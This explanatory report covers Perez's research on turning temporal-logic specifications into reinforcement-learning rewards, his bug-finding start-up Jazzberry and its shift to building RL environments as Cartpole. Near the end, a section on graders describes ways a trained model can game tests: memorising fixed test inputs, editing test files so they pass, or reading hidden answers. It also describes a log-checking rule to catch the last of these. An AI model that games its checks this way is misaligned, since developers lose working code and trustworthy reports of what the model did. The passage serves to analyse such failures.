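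The penalty c has to be large enough that resetting forever is never optimal. Suppose every policy that keeps resetting does so at least once in 20 steps on average. With c below −20, any such policy has a negative average reward, while a policy that eventually stops resetting has an average reward of at least zero. The best policy therefore resets only finitely often, and if the specification is achievable, it then takes accepting transitions forever. The finite stretch before the last reset can't cause the specification to fail, so the translation is faithful. As with ζ, the theorem guarantees that a suitable c exists, but calculating the threshold requires knowledge of the MDP.

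They learn with Differential Q-learning, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward instead of discounting. The 2026 article also covers MDPs in which the agent eventually leaves some states for good, but only for specifications whose satisfaction does not change when a finite beginning is added to or deleted from a run.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method on ten models with the group's own 2019 sink construction and the scheme in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019). They first trained all three methods without resets, trying 200 random combinations of settings for each method and model, with 10 million training steps per combination. On many models, neither older method succeeded with any combination, while the average-reward method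 succeeded with some on every model. This confirms the theory, but the comparison is uneven because both older methods were built for training in episodes.

In the fairer test, the older methods had their resets, the average-reward method still ran without resets, and all three were tuned by hand. Each method was the fastest on three of the ten models, and there was a tie on the remaining one. The table gives learning times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for four of the models.

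| Model (product states) | Average reward, no resets | Sink, with resets | Bozkurt and colleagues, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall (64) | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| adverse (507) | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid (5,183) | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 (15,426) | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Kazemi and colleagues' method is competitive overall, as they say, but it was the slowest of the three methods compared on the two largest models. Someone who can reset the environment has no clear reason to switch to it.

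### A reward ranked below the specification

The 2026 article also covers tasks with a second goal. The agent should find a policy that maximises an average reward, such as deliveries per hour, from among the policies most likely to meet the specification. It should never accept a lower chance of meeting the specification in exchange for more reward.

This can require infinite memory. Suppose an agent must visit A infinitely often but earns one point per step for staying somewhere else. If it stays away for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k+2), or 0.98 for k = 98. Staying away longer always raises the average, but it reaches exactly 1 only if the gaps between visits keep growing forever.

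The construction gets arbitrarily close to optimal with finite memory by using random spot checks. Most of the time, the agent collects the other reward. At each step, a check begins with a small probability β, and the agent then receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition. The penalty makes even the best step during a check worse than the worst step outside one, which gives the agent an incentive to finish the check quickly. For any tolerance, a small enough β and large enough reset penalties give a policy that meets the specification with the highest possible probability and earns within that tolerance of the best reward. Shrinking β towards zero while the trained policy runs makes it exactly optimal, but requires infinite memory.

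In seven case studies, the largest with 896 product states, the learned policies always met the specification with probability 1. The average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1 in one case and within 0.1 of the best in the others.

### A translation for every omega-regular objective

Le, Wagner and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024). Their translation to average reward works for every omega-regular objective and every finite MDP, and it has no setting like ζ or c that depends on unknown probabilities. It would cover the delivery robot's whole task, including the stairs.

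They first show that the reward needs memory. For example, a reward based only on the current transition can't make a car visit a petrol station exactly once, because a single visit doesn't affect the average reward over an endless run. Their reward machine therefore records every transition the agent has seen in the product. It uses this record to identify where the agent could apparently meet the specification forever, and gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there while following a designated set of actions. The machine revises this result if a newly discovered transition shows it was wrong.

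The machine is exponentially large because it stores every set of transitions. If the user knows in advance which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough. To learn a policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1 and ever smaller errors. With probability 1, all policies after some point in the series are optimal, but the learner can't detect when it has reached that point. The impossibility result rules out a stronger guarantee without further assumptions.

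This theorem is stronger than the one Perez and his co-authors proved, and it answered two questions that Alur's group had left open. The narrower method still has practical advantages because its reward machine stays small and it learns from one uninterrupted run. Kazemi and colleagues note that the general method relies on episodes instead.

### Extensions

Four other papers extend the approach. Omega-regular reward machines (2023) combine a specification with numerical rewards, so a designer can state both what must happen and what would be preferable. Recursive RL (2022) deals with environments made of several MDPs that can call one another like procedures in a program, and the group proved that a version of Q-learning converges for some of them. Regular RL, the 2024 paper with Dohmen, uses regular languages to describe sets of states instead of listing states one by one. Assume-guarantee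 RL (2024) splits a large system into components and trains a controller for each, based on assumptions about how its neighbours behave. The components' probabilities of success then give a lower bound on the whole system's probability of success.

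## Companies and public statements

### Jazzberry

Perez went almost directly from his doctorate to a start-up, which he founded in 2025 with Marco Dewey, a friend of more than ten years. The company, first called Prophet and then Jazzberry, joined the Spring 2025 batch of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Perez was chief executive, according to the page *Jazzberry* on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products.

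Dewey's background was in software testing. In his master's thesis at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, *Large language models and software testing* (2024), he examined whether large language models (LLMs) could automatically write test suites, which are sets of small programs that run a piece of software and check the results. The founders' pitch combined this with Perez's work on RL. They argued that LLMs were now writing a great deal of code and that the tools for finding bugs in it had not kept up.

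Their product was an AI agent, meaning an LLM that can issue commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. It worked in four steps:

1. A programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change to a project's shared code, on the code-hosting site GitHub.
2. Jazzberry copies the whole project into a small virtual machine, walled off from the customer's own systems.
3. The agent reads the changed lines first. It can then open any other file, install packages, and write and run code of its own. The output of each command goes back to the agent, which uses it to choose the next experiment.
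4. Jazzberry posts the bugs it has found in a table under the pull request. The programmer is free to ignore them.

The founders said the agent had already found serious bugs. In one case that Jazzberry described on Hacker News, a program treated every visitor as the first administrator in its database when its login check was switched off. It also gave administrator rights to anyone who had logged in properly but was missing from the database. In another case, a website's error messages showed whether an access key had the wrong format or only lacked permission, which would help an attacker guess valid keys.

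On 11 June 2025 the founders appeared on TBPN (2025), a live technology talk show broadcasting from Y Combinator's Demo Day, where start-ups pitch to investors. Dewey said that about 18 companies were using the tool and that it cost $20 a month per developer after a seven-day free trial. The founders did not say how many users were still on the free trial.

The other founder on the show, who must be Perez if the transcript separates the voices correctly, said that finding bugs takes many small experiments, so a small, fast model suited the job better than a large one. He said they had got a lot of use out of Google's Gemini Flash and planned to train their own model with reinforcement learning once they knew exactly where the existing system fell short.

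### Objections on Hacker News

The Hacker News thread of 14 May 2025 drew 34 comments, several of them sceptical. One commenter called it a waste to pay for a new virtual machine for every test when a static linter, a program that checks code without running it, could do the job almost instantly. Dewey agreed that linters are fast, but replied that running the code was meant to catch bugs that are hard for them to find, such as logical flaws that appear only along certain paths through a program, or unexpected interactions between changes.

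That answer is reasonable in principle, but one of the founders' examples supports it only weakly. On TBPN they described a bug where someone had changed a file path in one place and forgotten the others. A plain text search for the old path would probably have caught it. Another commenter asked whether they steered the LLM away from problems that static tools already cover, and neither founder replied.

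A commenter who worked on software vulnerabilities at MIT said that nearly every AI tool they had seen produced almost nothing but false positives (reports of bugs that don't exist) and missed bugs that a fuzzer could find in minutes. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs until something breaks. Dewey agreed that false positives were a real problem and said that running the code gave a clearer signal.

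The company went further in its replies on Product Hunt, saying that better sandboxing could "cut out all false positives" because each report would come with evidence of a real error. This can't be right in general, since running a program shows what it does, and whether that is a bug depends on what somebody wanted it to do. In the login example, letting everyone in as an administrator when the login check is off may be a deliberate convenience for programmers testing on their own machines, but giving those rights to a logged-in stranger is very hard to defend.

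In another reply in the same discussion, Jazzberry conceded much of this, acknowledging that its agent had reported intended behaviour as a bug in a few cases. It was working on a way for users to state what they intended. In effect, it needed a specification from them, though probably one in ordinary English.

A commenter in the thread asked how the founders knew the tool had any value, how many test cases they had, how they scored the agent's answers, and how they would notice if an update to a third-party model made the product worse. Neither founder answered, and a copy of the thread made about eleven months later still showed no reply from Jazzberry. The founders also did not answer a question about what happened when they ran Jazzberry on its own code.

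Without such figures, an outsider can't tell how many bugs the agent missed or how many of its reports were wrong. The public evidence that it worked consists of the founders' examples and some friendly comments. For example, a user at the start-up StarSling wrote on Product Hunt that the tool consistently caught small bugs and that they would not merge changes without it. This suggests the tool was useful to at least one user, but it doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong.

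Some of the company's replies on Hacker News came from an account called "mp0000", which was probably Perez's. The account wrote as "we" alongside Dewey's account, its letters match Perez's initials, and it mentioned a plan to train a model, as the second founder did on TBPN a month later. Nobody has confirmed that the account is his.

In its most substantial comment, the account replied to the MIT researcher, largely agreeing with the criticism and saying that purely LLM-based approaches were not enough. It said LLMs could catch "semantic bugs", where the code runs but does the wrong thing, which traditional testing can't find without a person's help, but a complete bug finder would need ideas from both approaches. According to the reply, the founders had long thought about having an LLM operate tools such as fuzzers and saw running code as the first step.

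Anthropic has since tried a combination of this kind. Its agent wrote property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs (for example, that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once). The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used Python libraries, including NumPy and Pandas. This supports the general idea in mp0000's comment but is not evidence about Jazzberry's own product.

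### From Jazzberry to Cartpole

By 24 April 2026, Y Combinator listed the company under a new name, Cartpole, with one employee. On 25 June, Y Combinator described its business as "creating reinforcement learning environments for training frontier models" (the most capable models at the time). Perez was the only active founder, and the company still had a team of one, in San Francisco. The old Jazzberry launch post was still on the page, so this is the same company with a new product.

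The change probably came after October 2025, when Trivedi's *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence* still listed Perez as "CEO and Founder of Jazzberry", although a professor's list of former students can easily be out of date. Neither founder seems to have explained publicly why the company changed course or when Dewey stopped being active in it. No record later than June has turned up, so Perez's position at the end of 2026 is less certain.

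The founders' plan to train a bug-finding model with RL may explain how their two-person testing company moved into the training business, though this is a guess. They would have needed many projects with known bugs, a sandbox to run each one in, and a program to score the model's reports. If they built all this, they could have sold the same kind of thing to companies that train much larger models.

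The new name comes from CartPole, a standard exercise in RL and the basis of the pole-balancing experiment that Perez ran with Hahn and colleagues. The agent pushes the cart left or right and observes the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* calls it the "hello world" of continuous control, after the first program that beginners write.

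In the AI industry, an RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, used to train a model by RL. One for programming might contain a project with a known bug, an instruction to fix it, a sandbox for the model to work in, and hidden tests. The model tries the task many times, and after each attempt the grader runs the tests and returns a reward, say 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned a reward.

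Developers use these environments on a large scale. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments running in parallel. *RL environments for agentic AI* (Fehler, 2026) reports that, as of 2025, Anthropic planned to spend more than $1 billion on environments over a year, though that guide appears on the site of a company with an interest in the trade. Idler, another start-up in the field, advertises in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Idler* that it has a multimillion-dollar contract with a leading lab. Cartpole's listing includes no customers, prices or sample environments, so it isn't possible to say what share of this market, if any, Perez has won.

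### What a grader can miss

With a grader, as with the hand-written rewards that Perez set out to replace in his research, the reward may not capture what its designer wanted. Perez doesn't appear to have connected the two in public, so the comparison that follows isn't attributed to him.

Suppose the hidden tests run a repaired function on 20 randomly chosen inputs, and the model's repair fails on one input in a thousand. The chance that the tests catch the fault is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the model gets full reward for a faulty repair.

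Fixed tests can be worse than random ones, because training favours whatever passes them. If every attempt uses the same 20 inputs, a model that returns 20 memorised answers gets the same reward as one that repairs the function. A model that can edit the test files may be able to pass them without changing the function.

Perez's theorems about faithful translation take the specification as given. In a programming environment, turning the specification into a reward is almost trivial because the tests serve as both. Almost all the difficulty is in writing tests that match the intention, which no reward translation can do.

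The theorems would also need adapting, because most of them concern endless runs in a finite MDP, while a programming task ends after a limited number of commands and has far too many possible states to list.

Temporal logic could still be useful for rules about how a model does its work. A grader that inspects only the finished code can't detect whether the model read the hidden answers while working. The rule against this is G ¬h, where h means "the model opens the answer file", and it has the same form as the delivery robot's ban on stairs. A two-state automaton can check the rule against the log of the model's commands, and the grader can withhold the reward if the model breaks it. Cartpole has not said publicly whether it uses anything like this.

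### Public statements about AI

Perez has said little in public about AI beyond his papers and products. His only activity on Product Hunt is a comment announcing Jazzberry. In joint posts, the closest he has come to stating a general opinion, the founders argued that LLM-written code makes better automated testing more urgent, and that checking complex AI-written systems will eventually take more sophisticated AI tools. Dewey added on TBPN that LLMs make different mistakes from people. People build up code bit by bit, while an LLM tends to produce a whole program at once and may leave out entire functions, in which case there is no faulty line to find.

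These opinions are about software quality and are consistent with any view on whether advanced AI poses a grave danger to humanity. Searches for interviews, profiles and a personal website turned up no statement by Perez on catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

Perez's research doesn't show whether he thinks advanced AI threatens humanity. In formal methods, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "never take the stairs", and a system that meets it is safe. A researcher can prove theorems about such properties without holding any view on the risks of advanced AI. Trivedi describes the group's aim as trustworthy AI that operates "safely, fairly, and accountably", but that description covers the whole group's work. Perez's present business doesn't show his view either, since people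 with very different views of the risks help to train frontier models.
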